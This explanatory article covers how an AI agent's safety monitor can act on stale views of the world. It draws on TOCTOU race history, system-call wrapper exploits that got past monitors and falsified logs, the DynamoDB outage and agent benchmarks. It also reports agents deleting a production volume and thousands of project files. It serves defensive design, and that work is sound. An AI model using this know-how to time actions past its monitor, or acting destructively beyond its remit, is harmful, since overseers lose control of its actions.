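# When an AI agent and its safety monitor see different versions of the world

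## How can an agent and its monitor see different versions of the world?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, a company database or a cloud provider's controls, that it uses to carry out a task over many steps. A mistaken tool call can delete data or move money, so developers often place a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor is software that allows each proposed action, blocks it or escalates it to a person before it takes effect. The agent and the monitor both rely on facts they read earlier, and the world may have changed by the time the action takes effect.

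The system that owns a fact holds its authoritative state. A bank's ledger holds it for an account balance, and a cloud provider's storage service holds it for a storage volume (a virtual disk that customers rent). A view is what the agent or the monitor takes that state to be, based on its latest reads, caches and logs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate computing infrastructure, assumes that both the agent and the software controlling it make decisions from views, without seeing the authoritative state.

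### The agent's loop and the monitor's cycle

An agent repeatedly observes, for instance by reading a file, reasons by generating text about what to do next, and acts by calling a tool. The tool's response becomes its next observation. Reasoning takes time, but as *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out, the environment in conventional training stands still while the model reasons. The paper considers this adequate for coding and most computer use, where little happens unless the agent acts. That is true for an agent alone in a sandbox, but much less so in a company's live systems, where colleagues, scheduled programs and other agents write to the same resources. A robot's surroundings also keep changing while it reasons. *Retriever* (2026), on robots that handle objects, treats observations and actions as separate streams with no shared clock, and an action can depend only on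 observations that had arrived when the software sampled them.

An agent's view of the world can be wrong even when no one else is acting on it. Zheng and colleagues mention a tool call that times out after the change has gone through. The agent then has a record of failure for an action that succeeded, and if it retries, it repeats the action.

The monitor also works in a cycle, which Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) call intercept-evaluate-commit in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. The monitor keeps a state *s*, which holds the facts its policy needs. When the agent proposes a tool call *t*, the monitor suspends the call and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ describes what each tool does. A policy Π maps *s′* to Allow or Block. If the result is Block, the monitor discards *s′* and sends the agent an explanation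 so the agent can try something else. If the result is Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the new state.

The formula has one state, *s*, but a deployment has both the authoritative state *s* and the monitor's record of it, *ŝ*. The monitor evaluates Π(Δ(*ŝ*, *t*)), while the tool produces Δ(*s*, *t*), so the verdict is guaranteed to be right only if *ŝ* matches *s* on every fact that matters to the policy. The only actions Δ takes as input are the agent's own tool calls, so when somebody else changes *s*, nothing in the cycle updates *ŝ*.

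*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) explicitly treats the monitor's record as a view of the world. The monitor builds its state from everything in the execution so far: instructions, tool responses, and confirmations. In one example, an agent tries to issue a refund, and the monitor blocks it because an earlier look-up showed that the customer had not yet shipped the item back. Barke and Murali argue that such facts have a source and a lifetime. A calendar agent that looked up someone's availability early in a conversation should look again before it books a meeting much later. A monitor that stores "not shipped" without the time of the look-up lacks the information needed to determine whether that fact is still current.

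### A deletion at 10:04

Suppose an agent's job is to cut storage costs, and its monitor allows it to delete only unused volumes. The monitor checks whether a volume is unused by consulting an inventory that refreshes every five minutes. The storage service carries out any valid delete request without checking for itself whether the volume is in use.

| Time | Event | Authoritative state | Monitor's inventory | Agent's view |
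|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The inventory refreshes | unused | unused | none yet |
| 10:00:40 | The agent lists the volumes | unused | unused | unused |
| 10:01:00 | A billing service attaches to the volume | in use | unused | unused |
| 10:04:00 | The agent requests deletion; the monitor allows it | in use | unused | unused |
| 10:04:02 | The storage service deletes the volume | deleted | unused | deleted |
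| 10:05:00 | The inventory refreshes | deleted | deleted | deleted |

The billing service loses its data. Yet the rule is sensible, the monitor applied it correctly, and the inventory entry was true at 10:00:00.

The inventory is meant to be a snapshot, a view of many items as they were at a single moment. If a refresh takes twenty seconds to read a thousand volumes, however, its entries date from different moments. (Databases offer different levels of guarantee about this, called isolation levels.) A monitor can detect an old view with a version token, a number or tag that changes whenever the item changes. Suppose the volume was at version 17 at 10:00:00 and moved to 18 when the billing service attached. A monitor that kept the 17 and checked the current number at 10:04:00 could tell that its entry was out of date without knowing what had changed. The token covers only its own item, so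 a court order to preserve the data, filed in some other system, would not change it.

The race window is the time between checking a fact and using it, here the two seconds from 10:04:00 to 10:04:02. The inventory entry was already four minutes old when that window opened. The commit point is the last moment when anyone can still stop the effect, here just before the storage service deletes the volume. An operation is atomic if it happens as one indivisible step, so that nothing can change partway through. If the storage service had checked that the volume was unused and deleted it in one atomic step, there would have been no race window. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that a monitor can prevent every forbidden effect under certain conditions. One condition is that decisions and effects happen in a single sequence, so that each check covers what has actually happened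 so far. For operations that overlap, Ferrando asks for either an atomic check-and-release or a separate argument that the overlap is harmless.

The commit point often lies in somebody else's system. *Matoi* (2026), a proposal for rechecking agents' authorizations, includes a pilot with the code-hosting service GitHub that runs its local check immediately before sending the request. Revoking the permission locally after that cannot recall the request, and the pilot sets no limit on how long GitHub may take to act. Whoever runs the system that holds the state can delay the commit point itself. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a production volume at the hosting company Railway, whose API ran such deletions immediately. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered the data and now holds every deletion for 48 hours, which helps if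 somebody checks the deletion again during that time.

### Time, copy, scope and identity

A view can part from the authoritative state in four ways, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

The most obvious way is for the state to change after the check. If the billing service had attached at 10:04:01, a live query at 10:04:00 would have correctly returned "unused", and the deletion would still have destroyed the data. Security researchers call this problem TOCTOU, for time of check to time of use, and *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the idea to agents built on language models. The problem also occurs in systems without AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces a large outage in October 2025 to a race between two copies of a program that installs address plans, which direct traffic to the servers of Amazon's DynamoDB database.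 Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in place. One copy ran unusually slowly, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main regional address, the other had installed a newer plan there. The slow copy's check "was stale by this time", in Amazon's words, so it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. A clean-up routine then deleted the old plan and with it every IP address for the service in that region. New connections to DynamoDB failed for almost three hours, and the damage to other services lasted into the next afternoon.

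The deletion in the table has a different cause. The change had already happened and only the monitor's copy lagged behind, so a live query at 10:04:00 would have saved the volume. Sun, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning about modern datacenter infrastructures using partial histories*, explain why components of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, work from cached copies. Kubernetes keeps its authoritative state in one central store, which constant queries would overwhelm. The caches lag, and they miss updates during crashes and network failures. A component that restarts and reconnects to a slower server can receive an older state than it had before. Refreshing more often slows the system. The developers of HBase, a distributed database, fixed one stale-cache bug by forcing a refresh before every atomic operation, and right afterwards someone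 filed a new bug report about the slowdown.

Scope is the cause that fresher data does not touch. A view can be fully up to date and still omit the fact that matters. Sun and colleagues describe a Kubernetes component that releases a storage volume once it sees that the program using the volume carries a mark for deletion. If the mark and the deletion both fall between two of its reads, it never sees the mark and never releases the volume, though each read was accurate. Ferrando states the general condition. Let τ and τ′ be two possible histories of events, obs(τ) the part of τ that reaches the monitor, and *b*(τ) the right answer to the question the monitor has to decide. The monitor's view is sufficient if

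obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′).

If two histories look the same to a monitor but need different answers, the monitor can't be right about both. It can block every doubtful request, but it will then block some safe ones. Filtering can also distort the monitor's view in a less obvious way, by making an old approval look recent. For example, if a rule accepts an approval from the last six events and the monitor's feed leaves out routine diagnostics, the monitor counts too few events since the approval.

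Identity fails when a name comes to refer to a different object. If an engineer deletes the volume "reports" at 10:02 and creates a new one called "reports" at 10:03, a verdict about the old volume now covers the new one. Sun and colleagues describe a severe Kubernetes bug of this kind, in which a machine restarted, consulted a lagging server and relaunched a program that had since moved elsewhere, so two copies ran under one name. A stale copy caused the identity error there, and causes often combine this way. Identity can also fail in file systems. In September 2026, the French site Developpez.com relayed a developer's report, under the title *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, that a clean-up script written by Anthropic's coding agent had deleted 48,218 project files. The script had failed to recognise certain Windows links, which make one folder appear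 at a second path. Abdelwahab suspects a similar problem in agents generally, that they often lack a correct model of the difference between "production" and "staging", the rehearsal copy of a system. That could plausibly explain the Railway deletion, although the account does not document what the agent took the volume to be.

### Who is current and who is stale

Agent and monitor read at different moments and often from different sources, so either can be out of date while the other is not.

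| Combination | With the storage volume | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent current, monitor stale | The last service detached at 10:03. The agent's latest read shows this and the inventory does not. | The monitor blocks a safe deletion. If a service has attached instead, and the agent requests deletion regardless, the monitor allows an unsafe one. |
| Agent stale, monitor current | The agent relies on its list from 10:00:40. The monitor queries the storage service and finds the billing service attached. | The monitor rightly blocks the deletion, provided its rule covers attachments. If the rule covers only permissions, the outdated action passes. |
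| Both stale and in agreement | Both have the volume as unused. | The unsafe deletion goes through with no alarm. If both have a free volume as in use, the agent never proposes a clean-up that would be safe. |
| Both current, about different objects | The monitor checks "reports" in staging. The request reaches "reports" in production. | An accurate check clears the wrong volume, or blocks a harmless request because its namesake is in use. |

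Wrongly blocked actions belong in the table too. If the warehouse in Barke and Murali's refund example had received the parcel a minute earlier, the same record would have delayed a refund that the customer was owed. Operators who often see a monitor make this mistake have a reason to loosen it. Letting the monitor use the agent's more recent view might prevent some of these errors, but it would remove the protection when it matters most, which is when the agent is mistaken or somebody has manipulated it. Ferrando rightly holds that a model's claim that an action has approval is not evidence of approval.

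*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) showed in a live run that an agent with an outdated view of a file can pass a check made when its action is executed. One session read a protected file and queued a change for approval. Before that change was approved, a second session obtained its own approval and saved a newer version of the file. When the first session's approval came through, the software that executes approved actions rechecked the requester's identity, the file's path, the type of operation and the version of the permission, and found them all in order. It did not check the file's revision number, so the old change overwrote the newer work. Because this was a single run, it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

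When the agent and its monitor both have stale views, their agreement is worth very little as confirmation. They may well have read the same cache. Even if their sources are separate, Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that participants who only exchange messages, without observing the world again, cannot learn anything that their combined observations did not already contain. If "still unused" and "in use since 10:01" produce the same pair of views, the agent and monitor cannot tell the two cases apart, however long they confer. If *k* situations produce the same pair of views and no action is valid in more than one of them, the best guaranteed success rate is 1/*k*.

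Heng tested this on a language model with 40 tasks. In each task, several teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to one shared setting, and the model has to work out which version is in force. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three versions were equally consistent with the log, and the model solved between 12 and 17 tasks, whether it reasoned longer, took a majority vote or split the work into roles. None of these results differed significantly from chance. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40.

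The monitor has the same limit and can guarantee only properties it can distinguish using its own state. *Matoi* therefore requires both that the components judging an action agree on which snapshot they are using and that any changeable fact they rely on be checked in its owner's state at the commit point. Disagreement between views is a more useful signal than agreement, because if two views of the same volume differ, at least one is wrong and a fresh query to the storage service is worth making.

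## How does a check go stale before the action it approved?

Security researchers described TOCTOU flaws in operating systems in the 1970s. Some of the repairs programmers tried worked and others failed, for reasons that also apply to a monitor for AI agents.

### One name, two files

Unix, the operating system Linux is modelled on, lets some programs run with more permissions than the people who start them have. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes how this went wrong in several versions of xterm, a program that gives its user a window for typing commands. xterm could save a log of the session to a file the user chose. It ran as root, the administrator account, which can write to any file, so before opening the log it had to check whether the user had permission to write to that file.

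The program checked and opened the file with two system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The first call, `access`, checked whether the user had permission to write to the file, and if so, the second call, `open`, opened it. Both calls identified the file by its name. If another program removed the file and gave its name to the system's password file between the two calls, `open` would open the password file even though `access` had approved the user's own file.

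Both calls worked correctly. `access` checked the file that had the name at that moment, and `open` opened the file that had the name slightly later. The mistake was to assume that these were the same file. Every time a program uses a path name, the kernel looks it up afresh, starting at the top directory and finding each part of the name in turn. Anyone who can change one of the directories along the way can change which file the name refers to.

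Bishop and Dilger put this into a formula. Let *w*(*I*, *x*) be true if an untrusted user can change what *x* refers to during the interval *I* between the check and the use. For a file *f* inside directories *d*₁ to *d*ₙ,

*w*(*I*, *d*₁/*d*₂/…/*d*ₙ/*f*) = *w*(*I*, *d*₁) ∨ *w*(*I*, *d*₂) ∨ … ∨ *w*(*I*, *d*ₙ) ∨ *w*(*I*, *f*),

where ∨ means "or". One changeable directory anywhere in the path makes the whole name unreliable, however well the owner has protected the file at the end of it.

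The flaw requires a gap between the check and the action, and an environment where someone can make a relevant change during that gap. The same code can therefore be safe in one directory and unsafe in another, which makes such flaws hard to find by reading code. Bishop and Dilger ran a simple search tool on the mail program sendmail, and it flagged 24 suspicious pairs of calls. They checked these by hand and found only five real gaps, but one was a previously unknown hole that let a user read other people's confidential files. They also show that no tool can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a flaw.

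### Four repairs

The most direct fix for a name that can change is to stop using it as early as possible. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number that keeps referring to that file whatever happens to the name. If the program opens the file first, then both checks it and writes to it through the descriptor, the check and the write must apply to the same file. Sendmail's author closed the newly found hole this way, replacing a call that took a name with one that takes a descriptor. The equivalent for the storage agent is to check and delete a volume by its permanent identifier, not by a name like "reports".

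Early binding fixes which object the action will affect, but the object's condition can still change. For example, a billing service can attach to a volume without changing the volume's identifier. The operating system must also be able to perform the check on the bound object. In Unix, a file descriptor gives access to the file's own permissions, but a user's right to reach the file also depends on every directory in its path, which the descriptor does not record.

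Combining the check and the use in one call removes the gap. For example, a program can tell the kernel to create a file only if no file of that name exists, and if two programs try at once, only one succeeds. A condition like this, tested at the commit point and atomically with the effect, is a guard. xterm's problem has a similar solution. The program starts a helper process, which permanently gives up its root privileges and then tries to open the file as the ordinary user. The kernel checks permission as part of opening the file, so there is no earlier result to go out of date. The helper then passes the descriptor back to xterm.

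A lock leaves a gap between the check and the action but prevents changes during it. This works only if everyone who could make the change has to respect the lock. Locking a file's contents, for instance, does not stop anyone from renaming its directory. The holder must also release the lock quickly. If a monitor locked a storage volume while a person considered an approval, the billing service would have to wait until the person decided.

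When none of these is available, a program can at least check as late as possible. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation for AI agents that operate web browsers, where an outside program can't freeze the page, or check it and click in a single step. The paper's fix is to look for changes to the page immediately before each click, which cuts the race window from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

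Shortening the window between check and action reduces the risk of an accidental change roughly in proportion. If a volume changes once an hour on average, at random moments, the chance of a change within a two-second window is about 1 in 1,800, and within a tenth of a second about 1 in 36,000. These figures hold only if the timing of the change is independent of the timing of the check. An attacker deliberately times the change to fall within the window, and ordinary congestion can also link the two timings.

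### Can a program make up for the gap by checking again?

Programmers had long believed that the gap between `access` and `open` could not be fully fixed without changing the operating system. Dean and Hu (2004) proved this in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. They assumed that a program can find out whether its user may open a file only by asking about the file's name, that no call both answers that question and returns a lasting handle on the file, and that an attacker can change the name in any gap they choose. The theorem does not cover the helper process, because Dean and Hu wanted a solution that was fast and worked unchanged on every version of Unix, and the calls for giving up powers differ between versions.

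The proof is short. Write the program's behaviour as a string of letters, with *a* for each permission check and *o* for every other call, such as opening the file or inspecting what was opened. Let *g* be the attacker's act of putting a good file under the name, one that the user may open, and *b* the act of putting a bad one there. The attacker plays *g* just before every *a* and *b* just after it. A program that runs *a o a o* then experiences

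*g a b o g a b o*.

Every permission check finds the good file and every other call finds the same bad file, so adding more checks and comparisons never reveals a contradiction. This is an instance of the limit Ferrando states for monitors, since the program cannot distinguish a genuine history from a manipulated one. Dean and Hu point out that the argument applies beyond files, to anything a program cannot check and acquire in one atomic operation.

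They then looked for a way out by weakening the third assumption. Suppose the attacker wins each race only with some probability *p*. After the usual `access` and `open`, the program runs *k* further rounds of the same two calls, and each time it confirms that it has opened the same file as before. The attacker now has to swap files between every two neighbouring calls. There are 2*k* + 2 calls, so the attacker must win 2*k* + 1 races, and if the races are independent the chance of winning them all is about

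*p*^(2*k* + 1).

In a million attempts on the unprotected pair of calls, their attack succeeded 14 times on a single-processor machine and 117,573 times on a dual-processor one, or about 8,000 times as often. Even so, with *p* at 0.1 and *k* at 7, the formula gives 10⁻¹⁵, which Dean and Hu judged adequate for most situations.

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated the scheme at this setting in a reply that shared the original's main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. Their attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris, all Unix-type operating systems. With *k* raised to 100, it still succeeded 100 times on FreeBSD, 83 on Solaris and 22 on Linux.

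The estimate of *p* was wrong because it assumed an attacker who could only guess at the timing, though the exponent in the formula was correct. Borisov and colleagues found ways to influence the timing and follow the program's progress, which made winning each race almost certain. If *p* is 0.99, *p*¹⁵ is still 0.86. Dean and Hu had named this kind of synchronisation as the greatest threat to their scheme and recommended random delays against it, but the attack worked despite random delays.

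Borisov and colleagues recommend the helper process instead. On their Linux machine it took 135 microseconds, compared with 30 for the repeated checks with *k* at 7 and 393 with *k* at 100. By the time there were enough repetitions to hinder the attacker, they took longer than the helper process, which closes the gap. Repetition is also a poor fit for an agent's monitor because it repeats the use as well as the check. That is harmless when the use is opening a file to read it, but an agent can't repeat an action such as deleting a volume or sending a payment just to see whether the result is consistent.

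### Wrappers around system calls

The closest precedent for a monitor of AI agents is the system-call wrapper, which security researchers built to confine untrusted programs. One such wrapper, Janus, suspends each sensitive system call, passes its details to a separate process that holds the policy, and then either lets the kernel carry out the call or returns an error. This is the same intercept-evaluate-commit cycle, applied to a program instead of an agent. According to MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025), the original designers wanted to keep Janus out of the kernel because kernel changes are hard to deploy and may contain bugs.

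Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls*, a 2003 account of building the monitor Janus, describes a failure that began in the monitor's own records. One policy allowed a web server to accept connections on a certain port with one network protocol but not another. Janus recorded the protocol of each network socket (a program's endpoint for communication) when the program created it, and looked up the record later. But its programmers had overlooked a call that can make an existing socket number refer to a different socket. After such a call the record was wrong, and Janus could approve what the policy forbade. The programmers had long experience with Unix and several other people had reviewed the code, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite years later. The fix was to discard the records and get the socket's protocol from the kernel.

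Even with perfect records, Janus had a race condition. To open a file, a program usually passes the kernel the address in memory where the file's name is stored. The wrapper reads the name from that address and approves it. The kernel then reads the same address to carry out the call. If another thread or process shares the memory, it can write a different name there between the two reads, and the kernel opens a file that the wrapper never checked.

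In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson tested three wrapper systems and got around all of them. Of 23 wrappers that came with one toolkit, 16 had at least one concurrency vulnerability. Some of the other seven checked only the number identifying the call, which the wrapper and the kernel read from the same copy. The length of the race window made no measurable difference to the attacker. The window was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles (about two to five microseconds) in one system and more than 100,000 cycles in another, which consulted a separate process, and the attacks worked every time in both.

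The same race can corrupt the log. Watson altered commands after a wrapper logged them but before the kernel read them, so the log listed commands that had never run. An investigator who relied on it would have been misled about what the attacker did next. Wrappers that repaired an unsafe request instead of refusing it were also vulnerable, because the program could change the request again after the repair.

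Watson calls the resemblance between a wrapper and a reference monitor misleading. A reference monitor, by the classic 1972 definition, is a checkpoint that nobody can tamper with, that every request must pass through, and that is small enough to analyse thoroughly. Wrappers don't guarantee that the request they inspect is the one the kernel executes, even though they seem to meet all of these conditions.

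Janus got this guarantee by copying each call's arguments into kernel memory, where the program could not reach them, and having both the policy process and the kernel use the copy. This copying took up about a quarter of the code in its kernel component. An agent's monitor can do the same by storing the exact tool call it evaluated and releasing only that copy.

Even a protected copy of an argument does not fix what the argument refers to. Watson distinguishes races over an argument's literal value from races over its interpretation, and copying stops only races over the value. Garfinkel went through several attempts to stop races over interpretation with rules about symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files. A ban on creating links to forbidden files did not cover links that already existed. A ban on creating or renaming any link did not stop someone from renaming a directory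 that contained one. Refusing to open a link covered only the last part of a path, but any earlier part could also be a link. These failures follow from Bishop and Dilger's formula, in which every part of the path counts.

### Enforcement at the object

Developers of operating systems eventually moved the check to the point where the kernel has already found the object. *Linux Security Modules*, a 2002 paper on the framework that Linux adopted, rejects the system-call boundary because checks there are open to races, may duplicate the kernel's own code and may lack the context for a decision. *Linux Security Module Framework* (2002) explains that a path name is still only text when a call arrives at that boundary. The framework waits until the kernel has looked up the name and made its ordinary permission checks, then calls the security module just before access to decide whether to proceed.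 The module checks the object that the kernel is about to use, with no second lookup of the name.

Putting the check in the right place is only part of the repair, because the object can still change while the module decides. Watson therefore wants the kernel to hold its locks on the object during the check, as a framework in FreeBSD does. Another framework, used in NetBSD and Mac OS X, lets a check consult a process outside the kernel. This gives the check more information, but the kernel cannot safely hold some of its locks while it waits for the answer.

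Linux now offers the same trade-off in two tools. One is a filter inside the kernel that can read only the values passed directly with a call and cannot follow an address into the program's memory. Linux kernel documentation's *seccomp filter* credits this restriction with preventing the TOCTOU attacks common among wrappers, but it also means the filter cannot read a file name. The other tool hands the call to a supervisor process, which can usually find out much more about it, but Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify* states that the mechanism is "not intended as a method implementing security policy". Dileo (2021), in *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs*, reports that security audits frequently find the wrappers' mistakes in tools that trace what Linux programs do.

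A monitor for AI agents is mostly in the supervisor's position. It can read the agent's instructions and reasoning, which a storage service cannot, but it works outside the service that will delete the volume. It makes sense for the monitor to judge whether a deletion serves the task, and for the storage service to check that the volume is still unused, as a guard on the deletion. This only works if the service offers such a guard, and many do not.

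### The outage of October 2025

The Amazon outage of 19 October 2025 came from automated programs that were all doing their assigned work, not from an attack. AWS has published the sequence of events in enough detail to follow step by step.

DynamoDB spreads its traffic over a large and changing set of machines. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new address plan for the service's network names. (DNS, the Domain Name System, translates names into the numerical addresses of machines.) Three programs called DNS Enactors install the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one fails, but this means that several programs write to the same records.

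An Enactor checks once at the start, then works through the list of names. It waits and tries again if another Enactor is busy with one of them. In the table, A is the slow Enactor's plan and B is a much newer plan.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan for the main regional name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that A is newer than the last plan applied, and starts on the list | Not yet involved | An earlier plan |
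| 2 | Has to retry at several names, while the Planner writes many newer plans | Picks up B and starts on the list | An earlier plan |
| 3 | Is still working through the list | Finishes installing B everywhere | B |
| 4 | Reaches the main name and installs A | Starts to clean up old plans | A |
| 5 | Has done its damage | Deletes A as many generations out of date | None |

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the main name stopped resolving to any address. Losing the active plan also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from installing another, so the automation could not repair the error it had caused. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m.

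The Enactors were protected against simultaneous writes. Each update to a name was a transaction, an all-or-nothing change, so two Enactors could not leave a mixture of two plans behind. *AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025), a write-up of a talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, adds that the system used locks and that unusual delays in acquiring them contributed to the race. (It counts three Enactors in the race, where AWS describes two.) But an Enactor checked whether its plan was the newest only once, at step 1, long before the write at step 4 that depended on the result. An atomic write could still apply a plan that had become outdated since the check.

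The Enactors usually finished quickly enough that the old check was still good when they reached the end of the list, and the design relied on that speed for safety. But an Enactor has to retry when another one is updating the same name, so the race window tends to grow when a conflicting write is most likely. The estimate of 1 in 1,800 for a random change within two seconds would be far too low for a system like this.

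The clean-up also relied on an outdated inference. It chose which plans to delete by their age, on the assumption that old plans were no longer in use. That was true of plan A at the main name when the fast Enactor finished at step 3, but at step 4 plan A came back into use there.

A guard on either operation would probably have prevented the outage. If the transaction at step 4 had included the condition "only if the plan in place is older than mine", it would have failed and left B alone. If the deletion at step 5 had required that no name was using the plan, DynamoDB would have kept an old set of addresses instead of having none. Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

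Later that morning an automatic safety check made matters worse. Amazon's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, test whether each machine is healthy and stop using those that fail. Because of a backlog left by the first failure, new machines went into service before their network settings had fully reached them. They alternately failed and passed the test, even though some of the machines were sound, and the automation kept removing capacity and putting it back. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal of whole groups of machines, which returned all the healthy capacity to use. Amazon has since announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove, which reduces the damage from wrong health checks but doesn't make the checks more accurate.

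## How often do AI agents act on a world that has changed?

The system-call wrappers that Watson tested had race windows of microseconds, whereas an AI agent typically takes several seconds to decide on a single click. How often the agent acts on an outdated fact depends on how long this delay is, how often the fact changes during it, and whether the agent notices. Researchers have timed the delay, and since 2025 they have tested what agents do when something changes during it, usually by making the change themselves. None of the experiments below measured how often relevant facts change during agents' everyday work, so most of their results are failure rates for cases in which a change occurred.

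### Seconds to click, minutes to finish

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent that operates a desktop computer. The software took a screenshot, sent it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and carried out the mouse or keyboard action the model returned. Over ten tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of tests for such agents, the time from screenshot to action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. That is more than a million times as long as the shorter windows Watson found.

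An agent spends most of its time on calls to the model. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) measured how two computer-use agents spent their running time. In one, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, model calls for planning and reflection took 76 to 96% of the time, depending on the application. In the other, planning and judging took 91 to 96%. One task lasted more than 40 minutes.

The length of the whole task matters because an agent often relies on something it read many steps earlier. The storage volume from the previous section changes once an hour on average, at random moments, so the chance of a change within 6.5 seconds is about 1 in 550. If the agent reads the volume's state at the start of a 40-minute task and uses it at the end, the chance that the volume has changed in between is 1 − *e*^(−40/60), or about 49%.

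Agents can rarely use the best fixes used in operating systems, because their tools usually have separate functions for reading and writing, and the model has to run between the two to interpret what it has read. Preventing any changes while the model thinks is also impractical. Xu points out that this would mean freezing the whole operating system, including the applications the agent is trying to use.

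*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) measured how slow reasoning affects agents' performance on timed tasks. It used a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar, shopping and other apps, whose clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one task, the agent asks some colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, but it completed none of the timed tasks. When its thinking time wasn't counted, it completed 34.4%. More reasoning made GPT-5 later, so it completed 5.2% of the timed tasks at its minimal setting but only 2.3% at its low one. On long chains of actions, raising the setting from minimal to high improved its score from 31.9% to 69.2%.

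Another group of Gaia2 tasks comes closer than the deadline tasks to testing whether an agent acts on an old fact. For example, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and has to correct the calendar if the friend later proposes another time. The simulator notifies the agent of important events before the model's next step, so the agent doesn't need to check for them. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking, completed 42.1% of these tasks. Some of its failures must be ordinary mistakes, since it also failed more than a third of the tasks in which nothing unexpected happened.

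The model could instead receive new observations while it is still reasoning. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* calls it the "stale state problem" when software adds observations to a model's context only after each action. The paper's training method adds every new state as it occurs. In the video game Frogger, where the player crosses a busy road, this lets the model change its plan before it walks into a car. The method depends on an environment that reports changes. A company database generally doesn't, so the agent has to decide when to check it again.

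Models from 2025 and earlier were poor at that decision. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote conversations in 76 scenarios, from stock prices to archival records. Each ends with a question that the model can either answer from an earlier look-up or check again with a tool. The same conversation appears with a short, a medium and a long pause before that question. At least five people judged whether each case called for a fresh look-up, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges were confident. The score is

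½ × (share of cases needing a look-up where the model made one + share of the other cases where it did not),

so a model that guesses gets 50%.

Without timestamps, the models had no way to tell how long the pause was, and the best of the 18 scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by making more look-ups, whether or not the case called for one. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts written by one family of models, Qwen3, contained a timestamp. A one-line reminder to be aware of the elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few others, while further training on such cases produced large gains in small open models. Training therefore seems able to reduce the weakness, but including the time in a prompt doesn't ensure that an agent will recheck an old fact.

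### Counting the opportunities: TOCTOU-Bench

In August 2025, Lilienthal and Hong published the first study of TOCTOU in agents built on language models, with a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench. They started from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle a simulated bank account, Slack workspace, travel bookings and office files. They removed the tasks designed to test malicious instructions and those that need only one tool call, which left 66. Each task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong checked these sequences by hand and marked 56 of the 66 tasks as vulnerable, meaning that a later call assumes that something an earlier call read is still true.

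Nothing changed during these tasks, so 56 out of 66 is a count of opportunities for failure, not a failure rate. A task in which the agent reads a bill and then pays it could get the label even if nobody ever edits bills in that account. Like the warnings from Bishop and Dilger's search tool, some of the labels may mark harmless pairs of calls. But the labels do show that, at least in AgentDojo, agents' tasks normally involve reading a fact and relying on it later.

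Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main model. The first rewrote the user's request to keep the agent from separating its checks from its actions. This cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. They attributed the small effect to the explicit wording of the tasks, which left the planner little choice of tools. Rewording also can't help much when the only tools available read and write separately.

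The second defence was automatic detection. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and listed the ordered pairs of tools that could form a check and a use. A program then watched for those pairs in the agent's calls. This method caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences among the reference solutions and 14% among the sequences the agent planned itself. The descriptions show that one tool reads a calendar and another writes to it, but the user's request determines whether the second call depends on the first, and the detector did not consider that request.

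The third was to fuse the two calls into a single tool, so that the model no longer runs between them. In the Slack environment, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Other users can still write to the workspace during that gap unless the service itself prevents them, although Lilienthal and Hong call the fused tool atomic. Fusing also means the model can't read the first result before it makes the second call, so it suits checks that a fixed rule can decide, such as whether a time slot is free, better than checks that need judgement.

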